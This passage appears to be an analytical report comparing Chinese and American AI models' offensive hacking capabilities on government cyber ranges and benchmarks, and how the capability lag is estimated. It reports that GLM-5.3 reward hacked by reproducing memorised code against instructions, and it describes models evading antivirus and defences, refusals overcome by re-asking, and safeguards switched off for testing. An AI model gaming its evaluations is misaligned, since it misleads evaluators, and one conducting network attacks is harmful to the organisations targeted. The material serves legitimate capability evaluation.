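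In Doing Life Advanced, the agent starts outside the network instead of inside it, with no login details. The only target it can reach is a website that AISI deliberately left exposed and vulnerable. The machines inside the network have security updates installed, and user accounts have fewer privileges, so a stolen account is less useful.

| Range | Where the agent starts | Planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
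|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside the network | Yes | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network | Yes | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | See below | No | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro completed one more attempt than Mythos 5 on each of the first two ranges, which is far too small a difference to conclude that it is the better attacker. The average step reached is more informative. On Doing Life, it was step 20 for K3.1 Pro and step 19 for Mythos 5. Their failed attempts must have stopped at around step 18 or 19, so both models usually completed most of the steps even when they did not finish. On the advanced version, Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 in its best attempt, and the two models' averages were again comparable.

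AISI concluded that both models can autonomously attack networks like Doing Life and work around the antivirus software. For a small company, this is more worrying than K3's success on The Last Ones, because the company simulated in Doing Life had taken basic precautions. But Martin reports that AISI also cautioned that "neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

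The December results also suggest that K3.1 Pro is much better at attacking networks than K3. It completed a better-defended range three times in ten, while K3 completed a weakly defended range once. The size of the improvement is hard to estimate because the routes differ in length and difficulty and K3.1 Pro had twice as many tokens.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range and, unlike the others, has no planted route through it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A security review found no known way to compromise the network, so an agent has to find a weakness that the designers missed.

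K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each made 12 attempts, and neither completed an attack. This adds little to the evidence that the two models are equally capable, because one could have come much closer than the other and still scored zero. It does suggest that neither would succeed often on such a network. A model that completed the attack one time in five would fail 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time.

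AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, solved the range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. All three models ran without their cyber safeguards.

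GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models succeeded in every run. For the first time on its ranges, AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools when the existing ones did not work. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

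An error in AISI's setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unintended foothold inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as a head start. The model still had to find the rest of the route itself, so a run that used the foothold is better evidence that a model can take over a network from inside than that it can break into a secure one.

The error could also affect the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro had the same foothold available, the foothold cannot be the main reason the Astra models did better. If they did not, the Astra models' easier start may explain some of the difference. Either way, the difference between success in every completed run and no successes at all is much too large to be due to luck.

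Zero Energy also shows that K3.1 Pro has caught up with the American models Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All three failed on the hardest range, K3.1 Pro in 12 attempts. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was out by September, a month before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and could regularly succeed on that range.

### Irregular's attack scenarios

Irregular says it built CyScenarioBench, its own test of multi-stage attacks, because tests of isolated tasks miss much of what makes a real attack difficult, such as having to work with incomplete information, and because the leading models had begun to saturate the older benchmarks.

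At the end of 2025, every model with a public result scored zero on the new benchmark, and some strong American models still did in early 2026. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, completed no scenario from start to finish, even though it could search the web and make up to 1,000 tool calls per run. Other closed models achieved the first successes around that time.

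The Chinese models followed within months. GLM-5.2 often surveyed the target and sometimes got through an early stage of exploitation, but it solved no scenarios. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model with a complete solution that Irregular could verify. In October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 gained access to protected services, set up alternative connections to move through the network, and coordinated its work across several machines. It refused none of the tasks.

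In a separate Irregular assessment, the American model GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios (90%), compared with 23% for GLM-5.3. The two models' tests were not identical, so the gap cannot be measured precisely, but a small difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain it. The gap is also consistent with the results on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the strongest Chinese model tested failed each time.

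Counting the scenarios a model solves at least once gives a model that succeeds in only one attempt the same credit as one that succeeds every time. GLM-5.3's three solved scenarios therefore show what the model can sometimes do, but not how often it would succeed. AISI's count of completed attempts measures reliability more directly.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory, although the firm had told it not to, and reached correct answers that way. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking the rules of the task. Irregular warned that a test that checks only whether the model succeeds would miss it.

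According to Pogorelec's headline, GLM-5.3 "cheated its way to correct answers". The violations occurred in evaluations separate from the 13 attack scenarios. They are a reason to be careful with the model's scores on tests where it may have seen the answers before, but they are not evidence that it failed to carry out the three attacks.

### What the ranges leave out

The largest omission from AISI's ranges is any security team or automated system that responds to an intrusion. An agent can set off alarms and try the same thing dozens of times without anyone disconnecting the machine or changing the passwords. The December ranges added antivirus software, but no one acted on its warnings.

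*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, first without opposition and then against AI defenders. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On a simulated military network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack within 48 minutes, before the attacker had taken over any of the 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the same defender did not stop the attack, but it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

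These results suggest that success rates on undefended ranges overestimate how often models would succeed against a company with a competent security team. They do not show how well such a team would do against the newest models. Opus 4.6 was the strongest attacker in the study, and the OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy came out months later.

The lack of defenders could also distort the comparison between Chinese and American models. Two models might complete the same number of attacks on an undefended range even if one moves quietly and the other sets off alerts at every step. If the range penalised alerts, the quieter model would do better. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 perform comparably on undefended ranges, but they might not on defended ones.

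RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders. AISI said after its spring tests that it was working on adding active defences to its ranges. Outside government, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces an open set of ranges that other researchers can run, with company-like internal networks and defences on individual machines. In its tests, leading models could already alter their attack code to get past some of those defences.

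AISI's networks are also simpler than most companies' systems. They are small and run entirely on the simulated company's own machines. Many real companies keep their email, files and login systems with cloud providers, so an attacker would face different permissions and monitoring. The Doing Life results do not show whether K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 could handle these.

The planted routes also make most ranges easier because the agent can count on there being a way through. Zero Energy does not have this problem, and the newest American models had their largest lead over K3.1 Pro there. But it too had no security team watching, so even the Astra models achieved their perfect record with no one trying to stop them.

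## Turning scores into a lag in months

Evaluators have to combine hacking test scores with release dates to estimate how long defenders have before a Chinese model reaches the same level as an American one. AISI and CAISI do this differently, and the choice of method alone can change the estimate by several months.

### Matching release dates

AISI uses the simpler method. It runs a Chinese model and a series of older American ones on the same tasks, finds the frontier American model with the most similar score, and counts the months between their releases.

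On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts their releases 4.3 months apart. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore reported a lag of four to seven months. The lower figure is for short tasks and the upper one is for attacks on whole networks, so the range is not a margin of error.

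The method requires a judgement about which scores count as similar. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's short-task score to that of Opus 4.5, which gives a lag of five months. But Clark reads AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. If the Chinese model had to equal or beat its American match, the match would be GPT-5 and the lag would be eight months. American companies release a new frontier model every two or three months, so date matching cannot be much more precise than that.

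V4 Pro's lag was longer on The Last Ones, where it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, so it was at least seven months behind. The headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, better than it fits V4 Pro.

The estimated lag also depends on whether the evaluator has found the earliest American model at the Chinese model's level. In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, and Faisal puts the interval between them at about four and a half months. If Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, could have done equally well on the same networks, the lag would be about six and a half months. The comparison used only 10 to 12 attempts per range, so K3.1 Pro could be somewhat better or worse than Mythos 5.

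### Putting many tests on one scale

To combine many benchmarks, including old ones it no longer runs on new models, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together from the record of passes and failures. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty, and a model that passes such tasks gets a high ability. Two models can be compared even if they didn't take all the same tests, as long as other models took both sets.

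CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, in which each task has a single parameter, its difficulty. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, the formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A) / 400))

Here A is the model's ability and D is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10. CAISI writes the same formula as σ(θ − δ), with ability θ and difficulty δ in units of about 174 points.

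Only differences between scores have a meaning. Adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an ability of 800 and GPT-5.5 an ability of 1,260. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

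The effect of the 460-point gap on success rates depends on how often V4 Pro solves the task. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, the formula predicts 61% for GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, the formula predicts about 99%.

CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which multiplies the odds by a factor of 11 to 18.

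To convert scores into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through the American models that outscored every earlier American model. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI started this line at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance from the Chinese model back to the American line, which CAISI put at about eight months for V4 Pro. Date matching gives the same lag here, because CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

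A trend line is less sensitive than date matching to when any one company released a model. But it assumes that American progress has been steady, and it is less reliable when a new model scores far above the line.

The eight-month lag also covers more than hacking. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so cyber tasks count for a fifth of V4 Pro's score. The one-parameter formula treats all five areas as a single ability. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, yet its overall ability was 199 points lower because it did much worse on abstract reasoning, hacking puzzles and translating programs into other programming languages.

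For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale to the cyber benchmarks. It found the model similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall capabilities and to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber capabilities. CAISI did not convert these matches into months, but the release dates imply lags of about six months overall and a little over four in cyber.

### The estimates

| Chinese or open-weight model | Evaluator | Domain | Method | Lag in months |
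|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | AISI | Cyber | Date matching | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five domains | IRT and trend line | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Four domains | IRT and closest US model | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Cyber | IRT and closest US model | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Cyber | Date matching | 4 to 7 |
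| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI | Cyber ranges only | Date matching with Mythos 5 | About 4.5 |

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is compatible with AISI's estimate of four to seven months because CAISI's covers much more than hacking. On cyber alone, the two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2.

The best evidence that the security lag has shrunk is that AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, since the same institute made both estimates. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag also fell, from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. But those models come from different companies, and CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its evaluation by the time it assessed GLM-5.2.

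### Which test, and which date?

A model's lag can differ from one benchmark to another. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, according to eWeek, which implies a lag of about two months. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored slightly below CAISI's result for Mythos Preview, a model from April. The lag on that test is therefore probably more than four months, although Z.ai and CAISI scored their runs differently.

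The choice of test particularly affects Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so K3's overall cyber score comes only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The other models' scores come from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes therefore gave K3 a wider margin of error.

A wider margin of error accounts for the small number of tasks, but it does not correct for an unrepresentative test. GLM-5.2 did better relative to American models on hacking puzzles than on building exploits. If K3 has the same relative strengths, a score based only on exploits makes it look further behind in cyber skills overall than it is.

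The release date can also be ambiguous when a company sells access to a model before publishing its weights. K3.1 Pro's lag behind Mythos 5 rises from about 4.5 months to about 4.9 if it is measured to the date Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Z.ai planned a two-week delay between selling access to GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights. The access date is better for comparing how quickly companies build models, while the weights date is more useful to defenders.

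### When the frontier jumps

The lag measures how long ago American models were at the Chinese model's current level. It can stay the same even while the best American model's lead in capability grows.

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. Without GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's table would have been Opus 4.6, which led V4 Pro by 199 points, equivalent to about three times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. V4 Pro was about eight months behind with or without GPT-5.5, because GPT-5 had reached V4 Pro's level in August 2025.

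The lag in months depends on how it is calculated, as Epoch AI's figures show. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking, into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months rather than four. Recent jumps at the frontier are a likely reason for the difference, because they increase the gap in points immediately.

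Progress in hacking has also sped up. According to gentic news' *Claude Mythos Clears All UK Cyberattack Simulators, Doubling Speed Revised*, AISI cut its estimate of how long AI cyber capability takes to double from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. A six-month lag would make the leading model about 1.7 times as capable as the follower at the slower pace and about 2.4 times at the faster one.

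This is why AISI could report a shorter lag in July even though GLM-5.2 was far behind the newest American models. The model had caught up with the frontier of February, just before the April jump. K3.1 Pro's results support AISI's December conclusion that the lag had changed little, but by then OpenAI's newest models had moved well ahead again on Zero Energy.

### Tests the Chinese models have not passed

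Neither method can fully measure the lag on a task that no Chinese model has yet solved. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range, was available by September. K3.1 Pro had not solved it when AISI published its results on 8 December, so the lag on that range was already more than two months. The lag will keep growing until a Chinese model solves the range, unless a Chinese model that AISI has not tested can already do so.

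The National Cyber Security Centre's forecast for 2027, which Martin quotes, is too broad to narrow down the lag. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the forecast is consistent with a lag of anywhere from under two months to more than a year.

K3's failure to build a full exploit on ExploitBench also gives only a minimum lag. Mythos Preview could build full exploits in April and K3 could not in July, so K3 was more than three months behind.

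Such a minimum can become an estimate when a later Chinese model matches the Western model's score. Anthropic's security researchers tested several models on 100 tasks from an internal exploit-writing benchmark. Willison (2026) quotes their finding that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. If 4% and 6% are close enough to count as a match, the lag is a little over four months.

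The lag also depends on how reliable a model has to be. On Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, closed models first succeeded in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed in July, a lag of roughly four to six months. GPT-6 Astra has since completed most of the scenarios and no Chinese model has come close, so the lag for reliable success is still unknown.

### Is the lag longer in security than in other work?

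The nonprofit METR measures a model's general ability to work alone by its "time horizon". METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. CAISI's method is similar, but it infers difficulty from the models' results instead of human working time.

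In 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. That is a lag of roughly 6 to 9 months, close to the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in cybersecurity over much of that year.

METR has no comparably direct estimate for the Chinese models of 2026. Its newer dataset contained no Chinese models as of April, according to a forum post by louismegatron. Limited capacity can lead METR to skip releases, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure even for the models METR does test.

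Using METR's older data, louismegatron argues that Chinese models could match American models' time horizons by attempting each task twice, and would still cost less. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, four independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as GPT-5.5's chance with one attempt. But attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because a model that fails for lack of a necessary skill will probably fail again.

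CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 allows the cleanest comparison for 2026, because CAISI used the same method to estimate the overall lag and the cyber lag. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four behind in cyber. Its weakness in software engineering probably explains part of the difference. GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but it scored only about 42% on PortBench, where an agent has to rewrite a program in another language. Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on PortBench in CAISI's May evaluation.

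Other general estimates are shorter than CAISI's. Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models equals the lower end of AISI's range for cyber. A Mozilla report also put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

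Moonshot's models, unlike GLM-5.2, seem to be further behind in security than in other work. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported results from a private benchmark of office work, in which agents go through large collections of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. K3 came second to Claude Fable 5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In the government tests that month, K3 was well behind the leading American models at both building exploits and attacking networks.

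K3.1 Pro shows a similar contrast between general and security results. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, but it failed on Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, on a different general index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. That is about a month and a half less than its lag behind Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. By early December, however, K3.1 Pro also trailed the best closed models on the Intelligence Index by 11 to 12 points.

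Typical estimates of the lag fall between about four and eight months for both security and other autonomous work. GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in security than in other autonomous work, while Moonshot's models appear to have a longer one, so these results do not support a general claim that Chinese models are further behind in security. The clearest security deficit is on the hardest tasks, such as Zero Energy, where the lag has no upper limit yet.

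## How test conditions change the gap

Chinese models look further behind when testers switch off the American models' safeguards, and closer when testers compare models at equal cost. Token limits can widen or narrow the gap. Some published comparisons use too few attempts to distinguish a small gap from no gap.

### Safeguards on or off

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters and monitoring that stay on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. AISI took the same approach in December and wrote of K3.1 Pro that "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it", as Martin reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

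This favours the American models, whose scores would otherwise include many refusals. It is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but it does not show what an ordinary customer can get from them.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models with their safeguards on. It ran each hacking puzzle in Cybench three times, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and counted refusals as failures.

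| Model | Country | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, verified account | US | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 86.4 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 76.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unverified account | US | 9.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 0.0 |

Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. It belongs to the same class as Mythos 5, which, with its safeguards off, performed about as well as K3.1 Pro on AISI's ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts at first, then scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two runs. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7 points lower in its later run, but Sol's score rose by almost 78 points, far more than that kind of variation would explain.

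*Pentest Tests* (2026), a small independent comparison, found a similar pattern. Models had 15 minutes to break into each of six misconfigured clusters running Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on all six, and Fable 5 refused all six. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 each broke into four. Claude Opus 4.6, an older American model, broke into all six without a refusal.

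Someone without special access may therefore get more hacking help from a Chinese model than from the newest American ones, even where the American models are more capable. The difference is smaller for customers the American companies have verified. Refusals also vary by task. GPT-5.5 refused only 7 of 117 attempts on Cybench.

Chinese developers sometimes restrict access too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The restriction no longer limited access once the company published the weights.

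### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. AISI did no model-specific elicitation in its July study and said its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do.

The choice of scaffold may not matter much on simpler tasks. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found similar success rates when it ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds at about $2 per task, but this comparison covered only one American model from 2025. A scaffold can matter more on tasks a model can barely do. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached code execution on a browser flaw only after Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool.

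An open-weight model can also score lower because its host configured it badly. To check for this, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. CAISI used the same general-purpose scaffold for every model. AISI used outside companies to host the open-weight models in its July tests.

Further training can have a much larger effect. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) found that open-weight models became significantly better at hacking puzzles after training on examples of agents at work. More recently, extra training by MopMonk AI let DeepSeek V4.1 Flash build almost 60% more exploits. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to retrain an open-weight model, while a closed model's developer controls who can retrain it. Tests of Chinese models as released can therefore considerably underestimate how capable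 others could make them.

Combining models may also narrow the gap. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which an agent has to find and exploit a vulnerability. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, but the two approached the scenarios differently. When the better of their two results was counted for each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7.

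The pair had twice as many tokens and two chances at each scenario. Opus 4.7 might also have improved with a second chance. Lebovic considers the comparison fair because a full set of runs cost $3.57 for V4 Pro and $129.24 for Opus 4.7.

### Do token limits hold Chinese models back?

Some security practitioners argue that AISI's token limits cause part of the gap. AISI counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent repeatedly rereads the record of its work, so it can reach even a 100-million-token limit sooner than expected. A model that writes at length reaches the limit faster, and one that handles long records poorly performs worse as the attack goes on.

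Some Chinese models write more than similar models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on a general index of ten benchmarks, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Willison quotes an average of 43,000 output tokens per task for GLM-5.2, compared with 24,000 to 37,000 for other leading open-weight models. These figures come from general work, so they do not prove that either model runs out of tokens while hacking.

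On AISI's short tasks, the limit of 2.5 million tokens did not put the Chinese models at a particular disadvantage. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the same American models when the limit was raised to 50 million. If the lower limit had held back only the Chinese models, they should have matched newer American models at the higher limit.

The evidence from the ranges is less clear. GLM-5.2 did not waste tokens early in The Last Ones, but its later stall might mean that it handles long records poorly. However, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in separate tests, for which the firm hosted the model itself. GLM-5.2 was again close to Opus 4.6 on short technical tasks but fell behind on long attacks. Because two evaluators found the same pattern, AISI's setup is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

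UK AISI and CAISI did not report how many of Kimi K3's nine failed attempts on The Last Ones ran out of tokens, so the token limit may explain some of those failures.

A strict message limit can distort a comparison. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on defensive tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it in a company's logs. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages, and an agent that runs out scores zero even for the stages it has already passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of 50 tasks. With a higher limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 out of 1.

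With up to 300 messages, two Chinese models scored highest. GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, scored 0.74 and Kimi K3 scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 5. Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as tied, partly because GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70 in another run. A limit should have less effect on AISI's ranges, where an agent that runs out of tokens keeps credit for completed steps.

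Higher limits can also help American models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI measured this horizon at 80% success instead of METR's 50%. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

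A low token limit can therefore hide an American lead. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's technical study of these effects, tested only American models, so it does not show whether Chinese models gain as much. Extra tokens do not help every model much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one unnamed model's score on Cybench.

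Giving models more tokens also cannot reveal a lead when the tasks are too easy. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its short tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens.

### What the same money buys

Models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. In July, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run Opus once, GLM-5.2 almost twice, or V4 Pro about 71 times.

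The value of 71 attempts depends on V4 Pro's chance of success in each one. With a 1% chance and independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 51% of the time. With a 5% chance, that rises to about 97%. But if V4 Pro lacked a skill that the attack required, all 71 attempts would fail. Ten attempts are too few to tell these cases apart, because a model with a 5% chance would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

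Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones. If its true success rate is 10%, it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which is similar to the best American models' 60 to 70% success rate on a single attempt. Against a real company, however, each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice the attacker.

Splitting a budget among many attempts may also be less effective for this kind of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where an agent makes lasting changes to its environment, such as software engineering. Network attacks also involve such changes, although the study did not test parallel attempts on its hacking tasks.

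Kassianik and colleagues compared models at equal cost by taking completed Cybench attempts and counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures:

| Model | Country | Success within $0.80 (%) | Success within full budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 76.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 55.6 | 74.4 |

V4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 but trailed GPT-5.5 at both spending levels. The strict spending limit hurt Opus 4.8 most. A strict limit on steps would have hurt V4 Flash, which made about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving puzzles after more than 800 calls.

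Chinese models sometimes cost more to use than Western ones. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved puzzle, V4 Flash $1.45 and V4 Pro $3.78. V4 Pro's cost advantage also appears smaller against a small American model than against Opus. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar overall ability, and found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

Prices also change quickly. CAISI's May report listed V4 Pro's lowest rate, for text the system had already processed, as $0.0145 per million tokens. Even at that rate, 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45, more than the $1.19 AISI estimated two months later.

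Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run, which appears to leave out the failed runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a more useful measure, proposed by the firm Irregular, that divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If K3.1 Pro's failed runs also cost $42 each, a success cost $140 on Doing Life, where three of ten attempts worked, and $420 on the advanced version, where one of ten did. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5, so it is unclear which model costs less per success.

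### What ten attempts can show

K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each had only ten attempts at Doing Life, so their true success rates could be much higher or lower than the observed ones. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the Clopper-Pearson method, which is standard and somewhat cautious.

| Test | Model | Successes | 95% interval (%) |
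|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45 |
| The Last Ones | Best US model | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | 0 to 9 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | Leading US models, average | 20 of 41 | 33 to 65 |

The two intervals for Doing Life overlap almost completely. Even if both models had exactly a 25% chance of success, their completion counts would differ in about four out of five comparisons.

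By "comparable", AISI means that the tests found no clear difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Mythos 5 succeeded twice, so K3.1 Pro would have needed eight successes for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% threshold). A true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected.

Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one would take almost 300 attempts per model, which would cost about $12,000 for K3.1 Pro at $42 a run. For now, the average step reached is better evidence than the success rate.

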